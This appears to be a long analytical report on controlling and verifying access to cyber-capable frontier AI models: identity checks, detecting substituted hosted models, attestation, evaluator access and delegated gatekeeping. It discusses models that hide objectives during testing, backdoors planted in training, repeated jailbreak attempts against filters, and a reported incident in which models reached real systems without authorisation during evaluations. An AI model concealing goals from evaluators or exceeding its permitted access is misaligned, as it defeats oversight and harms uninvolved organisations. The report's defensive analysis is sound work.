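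Credentials that hide a user's identity also make bans harder to enforce. A gatekeeper that knows only that someone is a certified biologist cannot stop that person from returning after a ban. To make bans last, it can require each user to have a pseudonym that stays the same at that gatekeeper but differs elsewhere. If investigators may need a user's real name, the issuer has to be able to recover it, and the user then stays anonymous only as long as the issuer keeps the name secret. Reusing credentials across gatekeepers also spreads mistakes, because one careless issuer can mislead every gatekeeper that accepts its signature.

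### Surveillance, exclusion and borrowed accounts

Verifying users creates a record that links a person's legal identity to what they ask a model. A scientist who fears political pressure over her research may worry more about that record than about the selfie. The selfie is sensitive too. The Next Web notes that templates of facial geometry may count as biometric data under state privacy laws. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that contracts restrict their use, and that nobody trains models on them. Separating the images from the prompts limits what a thief or a curious employee could learn. It protects less against a government that can order both companies to hand over their records, and Anthropic says it will respond to valid legal demands. It would be better to collect less information, with no identity check for harmless uses and a check of only a single attribute wherever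 that is enough.

Checks also exclude people by mistake. According to a support reply in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, staff could not override or explain a user's result, and verification did not then support "retries or appeals". Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and offers a form for people who still fail. Appeals take staff time and give fraudsters another chance, but people who are wrongly refused cannot correct an error if nobody tells them what it is. A gatekeeper could at least tell them which check failed and send disputed cases to someone who can accept other evidence.

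The last objection is that someone other than the verified person may be using the account, because thieves can steal accounts and members can lend or sell them. Anthropic limits the damage from theft by requiring organisations with Defense Access to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys at that tier and will require phishing-resistant logins.

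None of this stops users who willingly lend out their access, because they can log in with a security key and hand over the laptop. OpenAI makes organisations responsible for everything done with their approved credentials and lets them give access only to staff with a valid need. Like other penalties, this deters only members with something to lose. A gatekeeper could also ask for a new selfie during a session or look for sudden changes in location and working habits. Both checks add to the surveillance that honest users already object to, so it makes sense to reserve them for the requests that could do the most harm.

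## Checking claims about models and safeguards

Once OpenAI has approved the software company, the company has to decide how much to trust OpenAI's claims. It wants to connect GPT-5.6 Cyber to its own attack tools through AWS. It expects AWS to serve the model OpenAI tested, the model's capabilities to be roughly as OpenAI reported, and the remaining safeguards to work. If AWS served a different model, OpenAI's test results would not apply. If the model were more capable than reported, a thief with an employee's account could do more damage than the company had planned for.

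### Matching a file to a test report

For a model with public weights, the company could check the first of these claims itself by comparing the hash of the file it downloaded with the hash in a signed test report.

A matching hash does not show how the developer made the file. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that an outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from source code and confirm that the result is identical. But two runs of the same model training procedure produce different weights, because tiny differences in how the chips order and round their calculations build up over millions of steps. An attacker who broke into a training cluster could plant a backdoor in a model that was then released with a valid signature, and nobody could expose the attack by retraining the model and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus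 suggest using hashes for the stages that do repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and relying on attestations only for training.

The file can also be dangerous to open, because some formats allow code to run when the model loads. Researchers disclosed in 2024 that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contained malicious code of this kind. Tan and colleagues propose that the recipient's software reject unsafe formats and scan every file before anyone loads it. They have not yet measured how many attacks this would stop.

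If the company compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, the hash changes, and the original tester never saw the resulting file.

### Comparing the answers of hosted models

The company never receives the file for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so it has to judge the model by its answers. Asking the model what it is works badly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could often name their family and developer but gave correct details of their size or compression less than 5% of the time. They also found that a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which a host could add, made other companies' models much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

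Statistical comparison works better. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The study identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular services. Its main tool, LLMmap, sends a model chosen questions and measures how close the answers are to those of known models.

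Of the 24 services tested this way, 11 did not match the model they advertised. Another three matched, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they do not claim to know what the resellers intended.

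They also tried LLMmap on six services they had built themselves, three honest and three with a substituted model. It wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. A second method, model equality testing, checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. It wrongly flagged honest services about as often but missed 19% of substitutions.

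Even error rates this low could mislead a customer of a reputable host. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hosts substitute models. LLMmap would flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 30 honest hosts, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. A failed test is a good reason to question the host and test again, but it isn't enough to justify accusing the host of fraud.

A service can also pass the identity test and still perform badly. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's official service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Customers therefore need to test performance separately.

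Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded cloud companies and other resellers that document their sources, so the study's failure rate is not an estimate for AWS. But authorised hosts can also serve versions of open-weight models that differ from the original. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. The paper proposes a cheaper fingerprint based on one-token answers, since models have systematic biases even when asked for a random number.

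### Hosts that substitute only some answers

A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs only the text of the answers and a local copy of the advertised model. The local copy calculates how surprising each answer is. For an answer of *L* tokens, the score is

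*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>t</sub>²)

where both sums run over the *L* tokens. The surprise at token *t* is *s*<sub>t</sub>, the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy gave to that token. *H*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise one would expect at that point on average, and *σ*<sub>t</sub>² is its variance. An answer that the advertised model wrote should usually score near 0, and a score above 3 is rare.

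Honest hosts also change the scores, for example by choosing a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Such choices tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas substitution makes individual answers stand out. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the answers that score above 3. It flags the host if the count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of a range of legitimate settings.

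The researchers tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, using 200 requests per test. No service triggered a false alarm in more than 7% of simulated tests. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with answers from other models, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. A test cost less than $0.16 in usage charges and took two to eight minutes of graphics processor (GPU) time.

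In one combination, the test did not detect the substitute even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The false-alarm figures also depend on which services the researchers classed as honest, which they decided from the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of their settings. A host that had substituted a model undetectably would therefore have counted as an honest host that passed.

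The company cannot use this method for GPT-5.6 Cyber, because OpenAI does not release the weights. It also cannot count on getting the probabilities the model assigned to each token, which would allow a stronger test. When Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025, neither Amazon Bedrock nor Anthropic returned these probabilities. The company could instead buy access to the model directly from OpenAI and compare its answers with those from AWS. This might reveal that AWS was serving something different, but it would not reveal that OpenAI had changed the model on both services.

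Some differences are too small for these tests to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their *quantised* versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Model equality testing also rarely detected quantised versions of the smaller models. A quantised model may be good enough for most customers, but Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation could inadvertently affect its safety.

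A host can also cheat by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. The company can make this harder by testing with new questions that resemble its ordinary work.

Even a correct test result can quickly become outdated. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a customer can restore an earlier version of its own software, but not a hosted model that the developer has replaced. They want contracts that lock the version a customer receives, and a label on each response identifying the model and filter settings that produced it. The customer would then know when to repeat its tests, provided it trusted the host to label responses correctly.

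### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation replaces guesses about the answers with a signed statement about the software. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot inspect or alter. In one common design, the process has four steps:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures its software by computing hashes of the code it loads.
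2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the measurements and the public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, and compares the measurements with the expected values for software that it or someone it trusts has inspected.
4. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its prompts so that only that enclave can read them.

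The comparison in step 3 matters as much as the signature. Without a trusted expected value, the customer learns only that some unknown program is running on genuine hardware. The developer can address this by publishing the enclave's code and build instructions, so that others can build it and check that they get the same measurements.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this process to test results. The design is for a developer that will not share its weights and an auditor that will not share its test questions with the developer. Each encrypts its files for an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the record before answering. Each answer comes with a signed statement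 that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. The software company would then no longer have to guess from the answers whether it was using the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The enclaves could not use GPUs and had little memory, so the model ran on CPUs in a heavily quantised form. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising, and responses to toxic conversations. They compared the enclave with the same number of CPU cores outside an enclave, and with a GPU running a more precise version of the model.

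| | Enclave | Ordinary processors | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the price, mainly because it required a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without the enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but they did not build that version, and the largest models need many GPUs working together.

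### What attestation leaves to trust

A customer who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype that company is AWS, so if the software company used the same design, it would be relying on AWS's hardware to check AWS's hosting. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each customer can choose which to trust. But then a flaw in any of them could leak the model or the test questions. Researchers have already found ways to attack enclaves, and a customer needs to know whether the maker has fixed the version the customer is relying on.

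The score also applies only to the exact model that ran. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit a quantised version, prove that it came from the full model, and then serve the full model. But their own results on general knowledge differed by more than seven percentage points, partly because of quantisation. Dangerous capabilities could differ too, so a gatekeeper should want the developer to audit the same version it serves. The enclave protects the integrity of a test, but a weak test can still give a misleading result.

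A hash of the weights would not be enough for GPT-5.6 Cyber, because some of its safeguards are separate programs that monitor or block requests. The measurements would also have to cover those programs and their settings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes tamper-proof AI chips that could refuse to run a model without particular safeguards. Nobody has built these chips, and Petrie and colleagues accept that reliable testing remains an open problem. Such a chip could ensure that a filter was on, but the filter might still miss most attacks.

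Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware maker. The host would publish a fingerprint of the model's weights and then prove mathematically that a particular answer came from running those weights on the customer's prompt, without revealing the weights. But Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was already about a hundred times slower than a GPU. For now, the proofs are more promising for small models or occasional checks than for every answer from a large model.

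### What outside evaluators can see

The company cannot use any of these methods to find out how dangerous the model is or how well its safeguards work. Most customers start with the system card for that information. A system card can combine outside evaluators' results with the developer's own results and judgements, and these do not deserve equal confidence.

Anthropic is the only source for its test of Claude Opus 5.5 under its access tiers and for its claim about the strength of Fable 5.2's safeguards. Three outside bodies tested the model underlying Fable 5.2, but they did not confirm the claim about its safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently, but it had disabled the safeguards, so its results are evidence only of what the model can do.

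For each finding, a deployer should find out who ran the test, on which model version and with which safeguards, and who decided what to publish.

Outside evaluators sometimes have much more access to a model than customers do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who use versions of a model without trained refusals and with the classifiers turned off. This access matters because a customer whose request fails may not know whether the model could not help or declined to. Some evaluators also see the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell the difference.

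Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as token probabilities | Substantial |
| AL3 | Full internal access, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive |

The information can include the developer's internal test results and details of its safeguards, which help an evaluator find what the developer overlooked. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. They would consider AL3 for the largest jumps, or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

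Evaluators often get less time with a model than they need. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so short a time, an evaluator may be unable to design new tests or fix broken ones, and so may miss a capability that an attacker with months would find. Evaluators also often cannot verify what the developer tells them about the model. A statement that an outside body tested the model is therefore much less useful than an account of what access that body had and for how long.

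A developer cannot give all its customers the same access, because the access tiers are meant to restrict models without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even an evaluator could misuse such a model. They recommend temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do, and access to no more than each person needs. A deployer's best option is usually to rely on an evaluator that had this access, and to ask whether it tested the version on sale.

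### What a deployer can test itself

The company can confirm that a model has a capability by watching it succeed. If GPT-5.6 Cyber finds a flaw in the company's login system and writes a working exploit, the company no longer has to take OpenAI's word that the model can do this. The company learns much less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or a different prompt.

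The company is also well placed to test the safeguards in its own setting with its own tools connected, a combination OpenAI may never have tested. For example, it could use a second server that it owns, outside the approved addresses, and check whether the model refuses to attack it. Such tests can look like misuse, so the company should arrange them with OpenAI and AWS in advance.

If a company's safeguards stop all of *n* independent attempts, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of similar attempts would succeed. After 300 blocked attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts would succeed, the company would need about 30,000 tests, all of them blocked.

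The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's test of Defense Access, in which four of 50 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests because Anthropic ran ten exercises five times each, and repeating an exercise provides less information than running a new one. Running more tests would also not cover kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

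The company should run its tests through the service it will use. Zhang and colleagues used a known jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The official service scored 0.90, while the three resellers scored about 0.67. Someone who had tested the model through a reseller would have thought the official version was safer than it was. In a few other comparisons, a reseller's answers were more harmful than the official ones.

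The tests are also more useful when repeated. The company could keep a private set of requests, some that the model should refuse and some that it should complete, and run them every week and after any announced change. If the results suddenly differed, the company would know to ask what had changed before relying on old results.

### Whether partial evidence is enough

Seth and Sankarapu think that governments now ask for claims that tests like these cannot support. They examined 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other governance documents, and compared the evidence each seems to require with the access that outside evaluators normally get. California's SB 53, for example, concerns catastrophic risks, but outside evaluators usually lack the access to a model's internals that they would need to check some of the relevant claims. Seth and Sankarapu are mainly concerned about claims that a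 model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, which it could conceal during tests.

One objection is that decisions rarely require proof, since regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on evidence that failure is unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will face.

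Both sides have a point, and a short calculation shows where they differ. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and *d* the probability that the test would reveal it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability after a pass is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a test would detect that objective 60% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 4%, which could reasonably change a decision. If the model always recognises the test and hides its objective, a pass leaves the probability at 10%. A pass is therefore useful evidence only if the test had a real chance of detecting the objective. Repeating the test cannot show whether it had that chance, because a model that hides successfully passes every time.

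Researchers can estimate *d* by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such experiment, in which teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. They also cite work on *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. In realistic tests, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that emerged in training, and an outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to use a probe.

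Seth and Sankarapu admit that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile. A probe might detect something that usually accompanies deception instead of deception itself. They therefore propose that evaluators also disable parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the minimum standards, and the evaluator would publish the result even if it failed to reproduce the developer's findings. They say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone.

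Under this argument, the software company can still use test results for most purposes. It does not need to know that GPT-5.6 Cyber has no hidden objective before letting a researcher use it on an isolated test network, because the isolation limits the damage even if the model has one. It would need much stronger evidence before letting the model work unattended on its live systems. A bad result is also more informative than a good one. If the model attacks a forbidden server once in 300 tests, the company knows that the safeguard can fail, but 300 successes would not show how the model will behave in situations the tests did not cover. The company can reasonably use partial evidence to decide which precautions to add, but using it to justify removing precautions is much riskier.

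### The best available checks

The table shows the best check for each kind of claim, using methods that exist now, though not every host or developer supports them.

| Claim | Best available check | Who can perform it | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| This downloaded file is the one that was tested | Compare its hash with the one in a signed test report | Any deployer | How the developer trained the model, and whether it has a backdoor |
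| This hosted model is the one advertised | Compare its answers with those from a trusted copy or the official service | A deployer or researcher with access to both | Very similar versions, selective substitution and later changes |
| The host is running the tested weights and software | Remote attestation | A deployer, if the host supports it | The security of the hardware, and anything outside the measured software |
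| The model has a particular capability | Watch it complete the task | A deployer within its approved access, or an outside evaluator | How much more it could do with better tools |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Long, skilled testing with the safeguards off | An outside evaluator with enough access and time | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out or the model concealed |
| The safeguards stop most misuse | New attack attempts in the setting where people will use the model | A deployer with permission, or an outside evaluator | Rare failures and new kinds of attack |
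| The safeguards are still on | Regular test requests, plus attestation that covers the filters | A deployer, with the host's help for attestation | Changes between tests, and different treatment of other users |
| The model has no hidden objective | Tests of behaviour combined with examination of its internals | An outside evaluator with access to the weights | The claim itself, which no current method can establish |

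## When gatekeeping is delegated to hosts, vendors and customers

Under *delegated gatekeeping*, one party sets the criteria for access and another applies them. Under OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, organisations may give access only to staff with a valid need, but each organisation's administrator decides who has one. This makes sense because the administrator knows the staff and OpenAI doesn't. But OpenAI has to rely on an administrator it didn't choose, and it may never hear about it if that person misapplies the rule.

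### One model on three clouds

Approved organisations can use Anthropic's Mythos models directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets rules for Mythos and Fable that apply on every platform. One rule requires prompts and outputs to be retained for at least 30 days by default. The cloud companies apply these rules differently.

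The cloud providers also differ in how clearly they explain who approves a customer. In April, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that its account teams would contact the organisations on an allow-list, but it did not say who had drawn up the list. For Google Cloud, Gerstenhaber wrote in *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that "a select group" of customers had access, without saying who had selected them. Microsoft, by contrast, told Foundry customers that Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. An organisation left out on Bedrock or Google Cloud could not tell from these announcements which company to ask why.

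| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a customer for Mythos | Not stated in the launch announcement | Not stated in the launch announcement | Anthropic |
| Whose terms apply | AWS's terms and the model's licence | Anthropic's terms and Google's safety addendum | Anthropic's terms |
| Who may see prompts | AWS staff for Fable, unclear for Mythos | Google staff, and Anthropic to an unclear extent | Anthropic |
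| Who can suspend a customer | AWS | Google | Not stated in the catalogue entry for Mythos Preview |

The rules on who sees prompts changed within months. To use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they launched in June, Bedrock customers had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS had never shared this data with any earlier model's developer, and many companies had approved Bedrock for internal use because of that.

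AWS has since stopped sharing content with developers. Its own staff now do any human review a developer requires, and the old setting remains only to keep existing accounts working. But in November, AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* page still told customers to turn on sharing with the developer, and its data retention page listed only Fable models as requiring review by AWS. Customers could not tell from the two pages whether anyone would read their flagged Mythos prompts.

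According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google keeps logs of all prompts and outputs from these models for up to 30 days, and its staff may examine what its classifiers flag. Customers must also agree to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. But Anthropic told customers in July, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's monitoring software runs inside Google's systems, but neither company explains this.

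On Foundry, Microsoft runs the endpoint that receives requests, and Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft later added an option to host Claude models on its own cloud, but Anthropic's safety team may still review flagged content. Even customers who read the documents closely can be unsure which rules apply. In *Clarification Need*, Meyer (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Anthropic's own policy or its contract with Microsoft governed what Anthropic retained.

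Google Cloud also relies on an attestation from the customer. Before a project can use Mythos, one person must accept Google's safety addendum and state that they have authority to bind their organisation. Google's software requires that person to have a particular permission, which comes with an administrator role. The permission is not evidence of legal authority, so a junior engineer with that role could accept terms that the company's lawyers have never seen. A company can prevent this by giving the permission to fewer people.

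The terms leave much of the responsibility with the customer. AWS makes customers responsible for what their own users enter and generate. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms. It also limits Anthropic's liability for preview services to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. A customer might therefore recover almost nothing for a serious loss caused by an upstream mistake.

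### What a developer cannot see

In April, OpenAI warned of limits for customers using zero data retention or another company's platform. It explained that on another platform it may have less information about the user, the environment, and the purpose of a request.

Suppose a thief takes over a researcher's account at the software company and uses GPT-5.6 Cyber through AWS. OpenAI knows that it approved the company, but it can't see that the researcher's account is active at three in the morning. It also can't see which servers the thief has connected to the model. Without the earlier prompts, it can't tell that the account has switched from testing the company's login page to attacking a hospital.

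AWS could notice some of this if it retained the traffic. With zero data retention, the safeguards can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get through. If a filter blocks each version independently with a probability of 99.5%, an attacker who tries 300 has a 78% chance of at least one success. A system that kept a record of earlier attempts could suspend the account after 20, when the attacker's chance of having succeeded would be only about 10%.

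Retaining the prompts creates problems for honest customers, especially in regulated industries. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted to use Bedrock for health data but could not legally share that data with Anthropic without a further agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded with systems that look for patterns across requests while limiting what their staff can read.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. Prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, where only the customer's keys can decrypt them. When the system detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that appeals can choose to show OpenAI the prompts.

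Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system delegates more to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software looks for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends alerts to the customer's own staff. No Anthropic employee needs to review them. The customer then has to find people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

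A large bank's investigators are already trained and cleared to read its confidential records, so they may handle an alert better than Anthropic's staff would. But a fraudulent company would ignore the alerts, and an employee who misuses the model might be the person who receives them. Delegated monitoring is therefore safest with the customers least likely to misuse the model. For other customers, the developer should receive at least the category and severity of each alert, as OpenAI plans to.

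Anthropic has kept some control. Its filters still check every request as it arrives, and it can withdraw a customer's exemption from data retention. While it introduces the new system, Anthropic is offering a temporary exemption for the Fable models but not for Mythos, for which a mistaken approval could do more harm.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group outside Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group's members gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

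The group reportedly guessed the model's online location, apparently with at least some help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote two days later in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the guess drew on information hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup, about Anthropic's past practices.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. It did not confirm who the users were, how they got in, or how long they had been there.

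The April reports also did not make clear whether the contractor's employee had permission to use Mythos, or whether Anthropic or the vendor had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyber attacks, and the group described its motive as curiosity. Confirming this would require complete records of what its members asked the model to do during the two weeks they reportedly had access.

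The failure was that approving an organisation did not control what each person inside it could do or whom they could let in, though Anthropic's decision to hire the contractor may have been reasonable. Checking applicants to Project Glasswing more carefully would not have helped, since this access came through a company that worked for Anthropic. A developer therefore needs to limit its suppliers' access as carefully as its customers'. Someone with a good reason to use a vendor's environment should still need separate permission for each restricted model, so that they cannot use a model just because they know where it is located.

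David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 approved companies, and that a leak was therefore bound to happen. A calculation with invented numbers supports his reasoning. If 2,000 people with access each have an independent 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China had already breached the model, but a leak to a Discord group is weak evidence of that.

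### Test environments connected to real systems

People who run cyber evaluations are gatekeepers too, because they decide what a model can reach while it attempts an attack. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Anthropic's brief summary in September does not describe the test environments or identify who, if anyone, had vouched for their isolation. There may have been no formal attestation. The people running the tests could have relied on a supplier's description, a setting that a colleague was supposed to have made, or an unwritten assumption. The remedy for a false statement might be to demand evidence or impose a penalty, but if nobody was responsible for isolation, the remedy is to give someone that responsibility. Anthropic planned to work with METR, one of the outside bodies that test its models, on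 an independent review.

An evaluator can test whether the environment is isolated instead of taking it on trust. Before each test, a harmless program inside the environment can try to contact an outside server that the evaluator owns. If it succeeds, the test should not start. Even if it fails, the environment could have another route to the internet, so the evaluator should also block all outgoing connections by default and stop the test if the model makes one. These precautions take little effort compared with the possible harm to companies that never agreed to take part.

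### How errors accumulate

Four things must go right before only the intended people at the software company can use GPT-5.6 Cyber through AWS. OpenAI must approve a genuine company, AWS must open the model only to that company, the administrator must enable only suitable staff, and the staff must keep their accounts to themselves. Suppose each of these hand-offs holds for 95% of customers. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold for a particular customer is

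0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

With 200 such customers, about 37 would have at least one failed hand-off. Most of these failures might cause no harm, since an administrator who gives access to the wrong colleague has usually given it to an honest one. But the developer would have less control than the 95% figure suggests. For all four hand-offs to succeed for 95% of customers, each would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. If the company hired its contractor through an agency, adding a fifth hand-off at 95%, the chance of every hand-off succeeding would fall to about 77%.

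Each party here controls something different, so a good check by OpenAI can't make up for an administrator who gives everyone access. In the earlier example, by contrast, the two checks were on the same applicant, and an impostor had to fool both.

Independence is often a poor assumption. A fraudulent company that deceives OpenAI will also appoint a dishonest administrator, so its hand-offs fail together. If all the failures fell on the same 5% of customers, all four hand-offs would hold for the other 95%. At the other extreme, if no customer had more than one failure, all four would hold for only 80%. This could happen if administrators became careless because they trusted OpenAI's vetting. As long as each hand-off holds 95% of the time, the true figure must lie between 80% and 95%.

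The calculation also treats failures as accidents, but an attacker will look for the customer with the weakest controls and may need to find only one. A hand-off that worked at first can also fail later, for example when an employee changes jobs. If 19% of the customers whose four hand-offs were all still intact had a failure each year, and nobody corrected any, only about 53% would have all four intact after three years. How soon someone notices and corrects a failure can therefore matter as much as how often failures occur.

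### Remedies

Contracts can pass the developer's requirements down the chain. OpenAI could require the software company to impose the same rules on its contractor's agency, report suspected misuse within a day, and hand over records after an incident. Without such terms, the agency might have no obligations to OpenAI. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and the Discord group presumably hadn't. As with indemnities, terms that pass down liability are less useful than terms that produce information or quick action, because these can limit the damage during the misuse.

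Giving each person their own login and separate permission for each restricted model would address the failure in the Mythos Preview case more directly, because the company could remove one person's access without affecting the others. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers should reach Mythos models with tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system, although other Claude models also accept API keys. A token links a request to an identity in the customer's directory, but that identity can belong to a program that several people share. The company would then need its own record of who was using the program.

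Logs can reveal failures that permissions do not prevent, but here the evidence is split among three parties. The developer knows which organisations it approved, the host may have the prompts, and the customer knows which of its employees were working that day. If all three used the same pseudonym for each user, the host could report an alert to the developer without sending the prompts or the user's name, and the customer could then match the alert to an employee.

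InfoQ reported that AWS logged changes to the June data-sharing setting separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could have missed an administrator turning it on. AWS sends questions about suspected misuse to the email address on the account. It may suspend an honest customer if nobody reads that mailbox, and a thief who controls the mailbox can answer the questions.

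Confirming an approval with its issuer would not have helped in the Mythos Preview case, because the vendor could have been genuine. The host would have had to ask whether that person was allowed to use that model. The developer usually can't answer that, so the host would have to ask the vendor or customer that employs the person.

Permissions that expire quickly limit how long an old decision can cause harm. AWS instructs Mythos 5 customers to create a long-term API key. Anyone who copies the key may be able to use it until it expires or someone cancels it. Suppose the software company's contractor leaves, her agency takes three days to report it, the administrator takes another day to remove her, and her key works for up to seven more days. She could keep her access for 11 days. If the key lasted only an hour, she could keep her access for four days and an hour. Almost all of the remaining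 delay would come from people not passing on the news, so a short-lived permission needs a fresh check at each renewal. If her manager had to confirm her assignment every morning, she would lose access within about a day even if the agency never reported her departure.

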